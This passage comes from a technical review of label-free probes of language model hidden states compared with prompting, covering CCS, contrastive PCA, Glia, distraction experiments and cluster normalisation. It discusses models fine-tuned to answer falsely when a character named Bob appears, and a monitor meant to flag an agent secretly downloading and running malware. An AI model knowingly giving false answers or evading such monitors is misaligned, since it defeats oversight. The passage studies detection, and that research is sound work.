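Researchers can also use true labels from one task to train a probe for another, which makes the probe label-free only for the second task. The labels might come from easier questions of the same kind, as in the experiment with Alice and Bob. Canavan and colleagues' stress tests include harder cases of such transfer.

A probe can also be trained on so many tasks that it has to learn what they have in common. *Don't let the LLM speak, just probe it* (Padolsey, 2026) describes a probe that checks whether a text meets a criterion written in English. A large model generates a few thousand examples, each with a text, a criterion and a label. Padolsey feeds each text and criterion, followed by a fixed word such as "Assessment:", to a small model, IBM's Granite 4.0 micro. An MLP probe takes as input the hidden state at that word, about 70% of the way up the layers. Padolsey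 then calibrates the probe's outputs so that, for example, about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are positive.

The training examples need to include a variety of criteria. For example, the text "I used to hate this product, but honestly now I love it." meets the criterion "The writer currently likes the product" but not "The writer has always liked the product". A probe that measured only sentiment would get one of these wrong, because the text is the same in both cases. To fit thousands of such examples, the probe has to detect whether the text meets the criterion, and it can then be applied to criteria that were not in the training data.

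Padolsey recommends an optional step that trains the small model itself. For each example, the large model is given the right label and writes a sentence justifying it, and the small model learns to produce that sentence. In use, the process stops at "Assessment:", before the small model would write the justification, but the training makes the hidden state at that point more informative. The user needs no labels for a new criterion, but the original labels come from a larger model, so the probe may inherit that model's systematic errors across every criterion.

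How well a probe transfers depends on more than the topic. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, tested two trained probes on answers that Llama3-8B-Instruct had written itself. One was MIND, trained on data from Wikipedia. The other came from ITI, a method that trains linear probes on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, with their labels. CoE-R and Circe train no classifier and compute a score from how the hidden states change between layers, which Circe combines with other signals. The figures are AUROCs out of 100:

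| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI probe | 48 | 48 | 58 | 53 |
| MIND | 52 | 53 | 57 | 46 |
| CoE-R | 57 | 71 | 75 | 60 |
| Circe | 63 | 76 | 80 | 66 |

Both probes performed close to chance. Circe had some advantage because Miao and colleagues chose its weights using labels for a fifth of each benchmark. CoE-R beat both probes in every comparison without this advantage.

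The ITI probe's failure on TruthfulQA is the most informative because its training data included questions from that dataset. The answers were different, since people had written those in the training set and the model wrote those in the test. Du and colleagues found a smaller effect with CCS, whose AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 61 to 68 when they trained it on the model's own answers instead of human-written ones. The entropy probes that transferred well were trained and tested on different question-answering datasets, but the same model wrote the answers in both.

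## Accuracy compared with prompting the same model

A label-free probe takes more work than a zero-shot prompt, so it has to be more accurate to be worth using. In most published comparisons it is more accurate, by about 2 to almost 30 points. The margins are largest on tasks where the prompted model barely beat guessing, so a bad prompt may explain part of the gap.

### What a fair comparison needs

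Five things should be the same for both methods:

- the model, including whether it is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or an instruction-tuned one, which has also learned to follow requests
- the inputs, including any solved examples in the prompt
- the answer words, since "Right to audit" might work better than "yes" for a prompt as well as for a probe
- the correction for bias, because centring removes the average effect of the answer word for a probe, and a plain prompt has nothing similar
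- the amount of computation, because a contrast pair takes two passes through the model, and a prompt could use a second pass to ask the question in another way

Ideally, the probe and the prompt would also use the same amount of labelled and unlabelled data. A CCS probe learns from hundreds of unlabelled reviews, but a zero-shot prompt includes only the review to be classified. Bootstrapped prompting, which adds the model's own earlier answers to the prompt, is a closer match for the probe.

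| | Burns and colleagues | Scoville and colleagues | Maiya and colleagues | Canavan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same for base models; instruction-tuned ones probed but not prompted | Same | Same |
| Solved examples | None | Six for legal tasks, for both methods | None | None in the zero-shot prompt |
| Answer words | Same | Descriptions for the probe, not stated for the prompt | Same | Same |
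| Bias correction for the prompt | Even split | Calibrated | Options in both orders | None mentioned, but AUROC needs none |
| Passes per example (probe, prompt) | 2, 1 | 2 plus training, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |

### Four points in 2022

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with calibrated prompting on ten datasets. The table gives the average accuracy for each of their six models, in per cent:

| Model | Calibrated prompt | CCS | Difference | Supervised ceiling |
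|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | −2.2 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 | 90.5 |

Plain prompting averaged 62.8% accuracy, and CCS averaged 8.4 points higher. Adjusting the decision threshold for prompting alone closed about half of that gap.

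The four-point average gain depends heavily on T5, which accounts for 12.7 of the 20.1 points that the five differences add up to. Without T5, the average gain is just under two points. If we treat the five models as a sample of language models in general, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −3 to +11 points. The paper's abstract attributes the four-point gain to six models, but the average leaves out T0. Including T0 would reduce it to 1.2 points.

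CCS improved most on prompting with the models that were least accurate when prompted. Prompted T5 and GPT-J were right less than 60% of the time, and CCS was on average 9.2 points more accurate with these two. With the other three models in the average, it was 0.6 points more accurate. Two of those three, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, don't generate text, so Burns and colleagues scored them by how much more strongly they predicted "entailment" than "contradiction".

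CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the question. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. This may be partly because each CCS probe trained on all the wordings for its dataset, about nine, while each prompted answer came from a single wording. A majority vote over the nine prompted answers would have been a stronger baseline. If each wording is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the vote is right 86% of the time. Real errors overlap a great deal, so the gain would be much smaller, but it could still be enough to close CCS's four-point lead. Voting could also help CCS, though perhaps less, since its training already combines the wordings.

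### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each prompt to try to make prompting fail. They hoped the models would imitate the wrong answers in their output while their hidden states still reflected the right ones.

UnifiedQA's results fit that hope, at least when CCS used the encoder's hidden states. The other models' results mostly don't. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the prefix was added:

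| Model | Calibrated prompt | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-J | +3.2 | −0.5 |
| T5 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| UnifiedQA | −9.5 | +1.7 |
| T0 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

T5 showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT-J answered more accurately with the nonsense prefix than without it, and with DeBERTa the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS more than that of prompting. Across the five models other than T0, average accuracy fell by 1.8 points for prompting and did not change for CCS.

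It is also unclear whether the prefix misled UnifiedQA or only confused it, since correct answers had a similar effect. Burns and colleagues looked at which words UnifiedQA found most probable after film reviews. Without the prefix, these were "positive" and "negative". With it, irrelevant words ranked higher, many of them numbers like those in the prefix. They take this as some evidence that the model was imitating false text. But a model that predicts another odd number isn't giving a false verdict on the film. It seems to have stopped answering the question, which makes the comparison between "positive" and "negative" less informative about the review. The test usefully shows that CCS on the encoder can still work when the context is confusing, but it is weak evidence that CCS can detect when a model's output contradicts what its hidden states represent as true.

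### Glia's much larger lead

Scoville and colleagues reported far bigger gains in 2024. These are F1 scores out of 100, with Glia's sides named by pretraining:

| Model and method | Sentiment | CUAD | Learned Hands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 80.6 | 53.9 | 56.1 | 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CCS | 85.4 | 69.0 | 54.6 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Glia | 95.5 | 93.4 | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 74.4 | 52.2 | 49.1 | 58.6 |
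| Llama-3-8B, CCS | 57.6 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Glia | 95.5 | 75.9 | 51.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.8 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 95.4 | 91.4 | 81.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, prompted | 96.4 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 92.0 |

Glia beat prompting by 28.7 points with Mistral-7B and by 15.6 with Llama-3-8B. With Mistral-7B, it matched Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model 55 times as large and one of the best available at the time. CCS repeated its earlier success with only one of the two models, beating prompting by 6.2 points with Mistral-7B but trailing it by 5 with Llama-3-8B.

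The two small models scored very low on the legal tasks when prompted. On a balanced task, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 50 and answering "yes" every time gives 67, so an F1 of 53.9 on CUAD is about what guessing would achieve. Yet Mistral-7B's hidden states contained much of the information needed to answer. A labelled probe trained on just the prompt's six solved examples scored 80.2, whereas including the same examples in the prompt hardly helped the model. The comparison therefore shows that this prompt made poor use of the model, and a better one might have closed much of the gap.

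Scoville and colleagues probed Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and could have prompted them too, but they prompted only the base models at that size. The large models they prompted were all instruction-tuned. Prompted Mistral-7B and prompted Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct differ by 38 points on CUAD, and we can't tell how much of that gap comes from size and how much from instruction tuning.

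The answer words may also have differed between Glia and the prompted models. Scoville and colleagues describe replacing "yes" and "no" with phrases such as "Cap on liability" and "No cap on liability" as part of Glia, but don't mention doing the same for the prompted models. This can't explain most of Glia's lead, because in the ablation that kept the original labels, it still scored 86.5 on CUAD with Mistral-7B and 75.7 with Llama-3-8B, more than 20 points above the prompted models.

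With Mistral-7B, the new loss accounts for even less of Glia's advantage over CCS. Glia with the CCS loss scored 92.1 on CUAD, while CCS itself scored 69.0. Most of that difference must come from parts that the ablations didn't isolate, such as the MLP, or from several parts together. Scoville and colleagues suspect the parts interact.

### Small changes to a prompt

Formatting alone can lower the accuracy measured for a prompt. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that the prompts in Wen and colleagues' study ended with a space. Llama's tokeniser usually attaches a space to the start of the following word, so in the training text a separate space rarely comes before a word but often comes before a number. After "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end it may continue with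 a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with randomly labelled examples by more. On another of the datasets, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75%, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. They don't know why the results differ, but suspect that the prompt format contributed.

The Amazon prompt in Scoville and colleagues' appendix also ends with a space. If their code kept that space, it may have lowered the prompted sentiment scores, but it can't explain the legal scores.

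Adding examples with random labels to a prompt can improve accuracy more than careful formatting. Shrivastava and colleagues found that four such examples raised accuracy over zero-shot prompting by about 10 points on GSM8K and about 13 on TruthfulQA. Across their datasets, random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and a long prompt full of correct labels. Like CCS, this technique needs no labelled data, and its gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA are two to three times CCS's 2022 lead over calibrated prompting. A single zero-shot prompt is therefore a weak baseline, but the models differ, so we can't conclude that CCS would have lost.

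### Probes on instruction-tuned models

Maiya and colleagues provide the fairest of these comparisons. They tested 15 instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Each question offered two options. In three datasets, the task was to choose the summary or story that was better in some respect, such as coherence. Three others tested common sense, for instance with questions about which ending suits a story.

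Models often prefer whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. To correct for this, Maiya and colleagues prompted each model twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the probabilities. Write $s$ for how strongly the model prefers option A to option B, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for its bias towards the answer "1" in the two orders. With A first, the probability of "1" is $\sigma(b_1 + s)$. With B first, it is $\sigma(b_2 - s)$. The average favours A when the first probability is larger than the second, so when

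$$2s > b_2 - b_1$$

If the bias is the same in both orders, it cancels, however strong it is. With $s = 0.5$ and a bias of 3, the model answers "1" with probability 0.97 in the first order and 0.92 in the second. The average probability of A is 0.52, so the verdict is right. If the bias is instead 4.5 in the second order, the average is 0.49 and the verdict is wrong.

This is a better correction than an even split because it works on each question separately. Both methods then also use two passes. Even so, contrastive PCA agreed with the human ratings or correct answers more often than prompting did in every test but one, which used the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always beat prompting a much larger one.

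The probes' accuracy varied by task. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues trained contrastive PCA on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other five. The F1 scores were 0.98 to 0.99 on story endings and 0.95 on questions about short passages, but 0.70 to 0.78 on the order of events and the three text quality datasets. People disagree about qualities such as coherence, so a probe that recovers the model's judgement perfectly may still not match the ratings.

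The comparison still favours the probes in some ways. They learned from half of each dataset, without labels, while the prompts were zero-shot. Maiya and colleagues also give no rule for deciding which side of a probe stands for which answer. But neither point would explain why the probes led in almost all models and on such different tasks. These results are the best evidence that a label-free probe can beat a reasonable prompt on an instruction-tuned model.

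### Questions designed to fool a judge

LLMBar is a set of questions about which of two answers better follows an instruction. Its Normal and Natural subsets contain ordinary cases, while the others are adversarial, designed to make a language model choose the wrong answer. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Maiya and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones.

Prompting and probes trained with and without labels all did worse on the adversarial questions, but the probes lost much less accuracy than prompting on all but one subset. Tests with Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models gave broadly similar results, and the difference was clearest in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B.

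Maiya and colleagues describe this as robustness to a change of domain, which fits the probes because they were trained on one kind of question and tested on another. Zero-shot prompting has no training set, so its drop in accuracy shows that the adversarial questions are harder for the model to answer in words. The difference may arise because a polished but wrong answer affects the model's choice of next word more than it affects the direction the probe uses, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

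### School maths with base models

Canavan and colleagues let prompting use unlabelled examples too. They tested zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, bootstrapped prompts, CCS and contrastive PCA on the same GSM8K solutions, using Llama 3.1 base models. Prompts and probes could both do well on the ordinary version of the dataset. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and Canavan and colleagues describe the ranking from bootstrapped prompting as good.

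Using labels to choose the side and the layer helped the probes, since the chosen layer was the one where CCS did best on this same dataset. Suppose CCS has a true accuracy of 70% at each of the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers, and each layer is tested on 400 solutions. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would appear nearly five points better than it is. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but a lead of a few points on this dataset would still be weak evidence that CCS is more accurate than prompting.

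Two other studies allow a rough comparison. Wen and colleagues' CCS probe reached 67.0% on GSM8K, again with the best layer and side. If the studies are comparable, that is just below the 68% from Shrivastava and colleagues' prompt with 16 correctly labelled examples and far above the 51% or so from their zero-shot prompt. Their bootstrapped prompts would be closer to CCS.

The result doesn't hold for Alpaca, where CCS was hardly better than guessing. On the same model, by contrast, a prompt with one randomly labelled example did almost as well as a prompt with correct labels.

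### What a probe costs to run

Training Glia's nine probes took Scoville and colleagues about as long as the two passes through the language model, so they estimate that the whole method takes four times as long as zero-shot prompting. Training a single probe instead would reduce this to about twice as long, and with Mistral-7B it lost only 0.3 points on CUAD.

Four times the compute needed to prompt the small model is still only about one-fourteenth of what a model 55 times as large needs. That saving is one order of magnitude, rather than the "orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's abstract. Prompting an instruction-tuned model of the same size would take even less compute, so the saving matters only if the small model can't reach the same accuracy with a good prompt.

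The second pass can add very little computation in models that generate text. The two members of a pair have the same hidden states up to the answer, so one can process the shared text once and store the intermediate results. With a 1,000-token contract and three-token answers, this means processing 1,006 tokens instead of 2,006. This doesn't work with encoders such as DeBERTa, in which the answer also affects the hidden states before it. It doesn't help with Maiya and colleagues' two prompts either, because swapping the options changes the text much earlier.

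Burns and colleagues found that CCS often worked well when trained on few unlabelled pairs, and occasionally on just one, although results from a single pair varied a lot between datasets. For this test they used the prompt wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which takes labels to identify. A probe trained on one dataset can also work on others. CCS trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% from training on each dataset separately. They still centred the hidden states of each dataset separately, so a new task requires a batch of unlabelled examples but no new training.

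With the same amount of computation, the prompted model could also reason before answering. Processing a token of input takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing a token of output, so a second full pass over a 1,000-token contract uses about as much computation as writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The writing takes longer, though, because the model produces tokens one at a time. None of the four studies in the first table let the prompted model reason first. Scoville and colleagues told GPT-4o and the other large models to reply with only the label, and Maiya and colleagues asked for a single choice.

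### When the gap should shrink

If a prompt has accuracy $q$ and the supervised ceiling is $c$, a label-free probe that stays below the ceiling can gain at most $c - q$ over the prompt. CCS gained about half of the possible 25.8 points on T5 and less than a fifth of the possible 9.4 points on UnifiedQA.

T0's prompted answers and a labelled probe were both right 90.5% of the time, so the probe did not improve on prompting, and CCS did much worse. T0 had been trained on prompted versions of nine of the ten tasks, and some of the test questions were in its training data, so its prompted score is too high as an estimate for new tasks. But the result shows that training on prompted tasks can make the weights that turn the hidden state into an answer word as good at a task as weights fitted to it directly.

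Instruction tuning does something similar for a wide range of tasks, so the gap should be smaller in instruction-tuned models than in base models, especially on common questions with common answer words. Srey and colleagues' results fit this: their prompted instruction-tuned model beat their CCS probe by 22 points. But instruction tuning doesn't always remove the gap. Maiya and colleagues still found a sizable one in 2025, although they expect it to narrow as models get better at following instructions. A probe may have more room to improve on prompting in their tasks, because the prompted answer depends on the order of two options as well as on their quality.

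Letting the model reason before it answers should shrink the gap between probing and prompting on problems that take several steps. To check the claim that 347 × 28 is 9,716, a model that has to answer at once must do the multiplication in a single pass through its layers. If it can't, the hidden state doesn't contain the product, so no probe can read it there. A model that first writes down 6,940 and 2,776 only has to add them. Burns and colleagues list a related limitation of CCS, which needs a model that can judge a statement and does so while reading it.

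A probe can also read the hidden state after the model's reasoning, as in IRIS, which beat zero-shot prompting by five points. But by then the text may already contain the model's conclusion. If the reasoning ends with "so the claim is false", the prompted answer and the probe's prediction will both tend to match that conclusion, even when it is wrong.

The gap should last longest where the model's choice of words poorly reflects its judgement, as on the adversarial questions in LLMBar. Predicting how people vote may be another case. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) used seven models to forecast six national elections and describes probing as "sometimes more effective" than relying on the models' outputs.

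## Whether the probe has found the intended class

A label-free probe can be confident and stable and still sort reviews by something other than sentiment. Comparing its output with labels would reveal the mistake immediately, but without labels, researchers need another reason to believe that the probe has found the right class. Burns and colleagues offered one for probes meant to find truth.

### The argument from consistency

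Their case for CCS comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Truth is consistent under negation. If "yes" is the right answer to a clear-cut question, "no" is wrong, so the two probabilities add up to one.
2. Few other features of a language model's hidden states are consistent in this way.
3. So a probe that is consistent and confident has probably found truth.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is doubtful. Burns and colleagues presented it as likely without proving it, and Farquhar and colleagues argued against it with two theorems.

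For the first, take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether a review has an even number of words. Let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then

$$\text{consistency} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0$$

$$\text{confidence} = \min(h,\,1-h)^2 = 0$$

The CCS loss is at its minimum, and the averaged prediction is $h$. A probe that detects even word counts therefore scores as well on this loss as one that detects truth.

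The second theorem starts from an imperfect probe, such as one that gives a review the probabilities (0.9, 0.2). Replacing each probability by its complement gives (0.1, 0.8), which reverses the classification but leaves the symmetrised loss at 0.02. One can do this for any selection of reviews. So for every trained probe and every possible way of classifying the reviews, another probe classifies them that way with the same loss.

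Both theorems are about the loss and don't cover training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training may not find the rival probes, and that a linear probe may not be able to express them.

### What a linear probe can fit

On a small dataset, requiring the probe to be linear rules out very little. With 600 pairs and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, almost the only constraint is centring, which makes the scores in each group add up to zero. To put 400 of the reviews on one side and 200 on the other, for example, we can give the first 400 pairs the scores (1, −1) and the other 200 the scores (−2, 2). Multiplying the weights by ten then pushes every probability close to 0 or 1, and the loss almost vanishes. There are about $4 \times 10^{180}$ ways to divide 600 reviews, and a linear probe can produce all of them except the two that put every review on the same side.

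Nearly all of these divisions fit the sample only by chance and would be useless on new reviews. CCS does far better than that on held-out data, so training must be more likely to find some directions than others. As the ablations of its loss suggested, these are the directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. The probe's result therefore depends on which feature is most salient.

More unlabelled data makes a probe less likely to fit an accidental division of the pairs. With 10,000 pairs, a linear probe can no longer fit an arbitrary division, so it could find word-count parity only if that feature were present in the hidden states. But more data does not stop a probe from finding a distracting feature that the model represents.

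### Transfer between tasks

The best evidence that probes find something general comes from testing them on tasks they were not trained on. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others. On most datasets, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on that dataset, even when the answer words changed from "yes" and "no" to "positive" and "negative". Training on film reviews worked about as well as training on encyclopedia topics. A probe that had learned a quirk of one dataset, such as which answer word is more often right, would not have transferred this well.

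Maiya and colleagues have stronger results, because they compared label-free probes with labelled ones. They trained probes on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five, which gave 30 comparisons. Contrastive PCA had the higher F1 in 22, tied in three, and trailed by 0.01 in five. Its average F1 was 0.83, against 0.73 for the labelled probes. When trained on judging summaries (SummEval) and tested on story endings, the labelled probe scored 0.78 and contrastive PCA scored 0.99. The labelled directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, whereas most of the label-free directions were similar. Maiya and colleagues suggest that labels lead a probe to learn details of its own task, and that contrast pairs bring out a feature the tasks share.

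It is less clear what the shared feature is. It could be truth, the answer a typical person would give, or how well the last word fits the text before it. These coincide on summaries, story endings and film reviews, so transfer among such tasks cannot show which one the probe has found. A transferred probe also has to outperform random probes, which do surprisingly well on some easy datasets.

Probes also don't always transfer. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a labelled method on data that included negated statements, and report that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. They also argue that consistency alone can't identify truth, even if language models have beliefs, which agrees with the theorems. Later work found that probes handle negation better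 in larger models, so the conceptual objection is now stronger than the empirical one.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of a distracting feature by adding one to film reviews given to the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They appended "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the contrast pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. The label-free methods classified sentiment well with the ordinary prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. Contrastive PCA and k-means separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead. Many CCS probes did too, some perfectly, while others that differed only in their random initialization did not. Probes trained with labels could still classify sentiment, so the hidden states still contained that information.

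This is odd because both members of a pair end in the same word, so subtracting one from the other should remove that word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers the explanation that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 if the completion is correct and −1 if not. The second entry is 3 for "positive" with Banana or "negative" with Shed, and −3 for the other two combinations.

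| Review | Class | Word | After "positive" | After "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | Banana | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 6) |
| B | positive | Shed | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (2, −6) |
| C | negative | Banana | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | (−2, 6) |
| D | negative | Shed | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) | (−2, −6) |

The mean of each completion group is already zero, so centring changes nothing. The two scores in each pair are exact opposites for both entries, so both are perfectly consistent. The second entry varies more, so contrastive PCA selects it and sorts the reviews by their last word.

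Real reviews don't end with "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, gave a review, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the reply "I think it is", followed by the answer word. At every layer they tried, the probes predicted Alice's opinion, and their predictions depended little on the review.

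The probes may have found Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the text. The prompt partly explains this. If everyone always copies Alice, then "I think it is positive" is the more likely ending when Alice has said "positive", whatever the review says. A probe that follows Alice may therefore be right about how the text continues, but that doesn't help someone who wants to classify reviews.

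The results varied by model. In T5-FLAN-XXL, which is instruction-tuned, random words distracted the probes less, and the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times before the probes followed it. In Chinchilla, Alice's implicit bias against companies misled almost half of the CCS probes but hardly affected contrastive PCA. It had no visible effect on any method in T5-FLAN-XXL. *Cluster-norm* did not reproduce the effect of this bias in three other models, and generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. The experiments show that a probe can find a salient feature instead of the intended class, but not how often this happens with ordinary prompts.

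### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues built something close to a test in which a model knowingly answers falsely, which Burns and colleagues lacked. They fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. For Bob, a review counts as positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words, and a sum counts as right if its first digit is one too high, so the right answer to 34 + 25 is 69 instead of 59.

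Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones mostly still predicted what was true. A probe that matched Bob's rules would have an AUROC of 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. CCS and contrastive PCA closed 54% of the gap between these values, reaching about 0.71. The best labelled probe reached 0.79.

Labelled probes from late layers sometimes did well on Alice's questions but followed the model's output on Bob's. The two label-free methods, CCS and contrastive PCA, rarely did this. How well they did on Alice's questions closely predicted how well they did on Bob's, so a small labelled test on trusted questions would have shown whether they were likely to work for Bob. However, they often did not work very well for Alice either.

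However, this success depended on the choice of training data. Choosing it required knowing which questions were easy and which answers could be trusted, and anyone who knew that could have labelled those examples. Training on all the data, as label-free methods are meant to allow, made both methods much worse, perhaps because a probe detects the name in the prompt instead of the intended class, as it does with Banana and Shed. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised.

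Wording mattered as much as the data. The table shows the share of the gap closed with Mistral 7B when all examples in a dataset used the same template, when they used ten or more varied templates, and when the varied templates were placed inside a standard frame ending with the question "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Probe | Trained on | One template | Varied | Varied, standard question |
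|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Alice, easy | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CCS | Everything | 23% | −5% | 39% |
| Contrastive PCA | Alice, easy | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| Contrastive PCA | Everything | 35% | −5% | 67% |
| Labelled, on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 87% | 83% | 65% |

Varied templates made the label-free probes fail but barely affected the labelled one, so the hidden states still encoded truth, but it was no longer salient. The standard question made it salient again, and even let contrastive PCA do well on the full mixture. Asking the same plain question in every prompt seems to be one of the easiest ways to make the intended class salient, though these results come from a single model.

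### Distractions that occur in practice

Canavan and colleagues tested both prompts and probes with distractions meant to be more like those in real data. In their first experiment, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a school maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and had it judge the claim that the first was better. They then added a sentence like "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 72", choosing at random which solution the professor backed. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. For most methods, it fell by less than 5 points when they changed the punctuation of one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. The professor's opinion is probably the most salient of the three distractions.

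Following the professor is reasonable, since in ordinary text a professor's answer is good evidence. But the method gives the user no way to specify that this professor is right only half the time.

The second experiment used public statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each had a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed with the political labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still gave answers that agreed better with the political labels than with the factual ones. This includes the zero-shot and bootstrapped prompts, so asking the model directly did not avoid the problem.

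The third used comments from news sites, with one question about whether a comment was toxic and another about whether it was sexually explicit. When the question was about explicitness, almost every method followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception here, and the ensembles failed.

These two experiments are more worrying than the one with the professor because the distracting feature was already in the texts, as an unpleasant ending was in the COPA questions, and nobody had to insert it. The experiments also matter for ordinary classification, since a company that wanted to filter explicit comments could easily end up filtering rude ones instead.

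### One-sided training data

Salience also depends on how balanced the classes are, which is why CCS and contrastive PCA did badly after training only on correct maths solutions. Canavan and colleagues' test on shell commands is closer to real use, because attacks are rare and an unlabelled log may contain none. Each example was a sequence of ten commands. In the safe ones GPT-4o mini was doing its assigned task, and in the malicious ones it also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method got above an AUROC of 0.75 except a linear probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The balance of the commands can't affect that probe, because it isn't trained on them. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

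Prompting also scored no higher than 0.75. A zero-shot prompt has no training set, so imbalance can't explain its result, and the task must be hard for other reasons. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), their own summary of the work, adds that the label-free methods already did poorly on a balanced training set, and attributes this to salient features such as length. Some scores could also be too high, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, and a classifier could improve its score by recognising that model's commands.

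### Questions without an answer

Some inputs belong to neither class, like the political opinions that Canavan and colleagues mixed with maths solutions. Their measure of confidence is the share of the variance in scores that comes from within the maths:

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(M)}{\tfrac12 \text{Var}(M) + \tfrac12 \text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2}$$

$M$ and $P$ are the scores of the maths solutions and the opinions, and $\mu$ denotes their means. If the means are equal and the variance is 1 for the maths scores and 0.05 for the opinion scores, the share is 95%. The methods without suitable labels all had shares below 60%. Under the formula, a method can fail in two ways.

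If a method treats opinions like facts, the variances are about equal and the share is near 50%. Bootstrapped prompting did this and marked all the liberal answers as correct. If the method mainly separates maths from politics, the last term grows. With variances of 1 and means 4 apart, the share is 10%. CCS failed in this second way, which is another case of a probe finding the most obvious difference in its training data. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is artificial and that this made the second failure more likely. But a set of contracts may also contain clauses to which a question doesn't apply, and a confident score doesn't mean that the question applies.

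### Three attempts at a repair

**Cluster normalisation.** This method groups the pairs by the average of their two hidden states, and centres and rescales each group separately. In the Banana and Shed example, the last word is the same in both members of a pair, so it survives in the average and the pairs fall into a Banana group and a Shed group. In the Banana group, the "positive" completions of A and C are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a mean of (0, 3). Subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the distraction is gone and correctness remains. With Mistral-7B, *Cluster-norm* reports these accuracies on film reviews:

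| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Contrastive PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Contrastive PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

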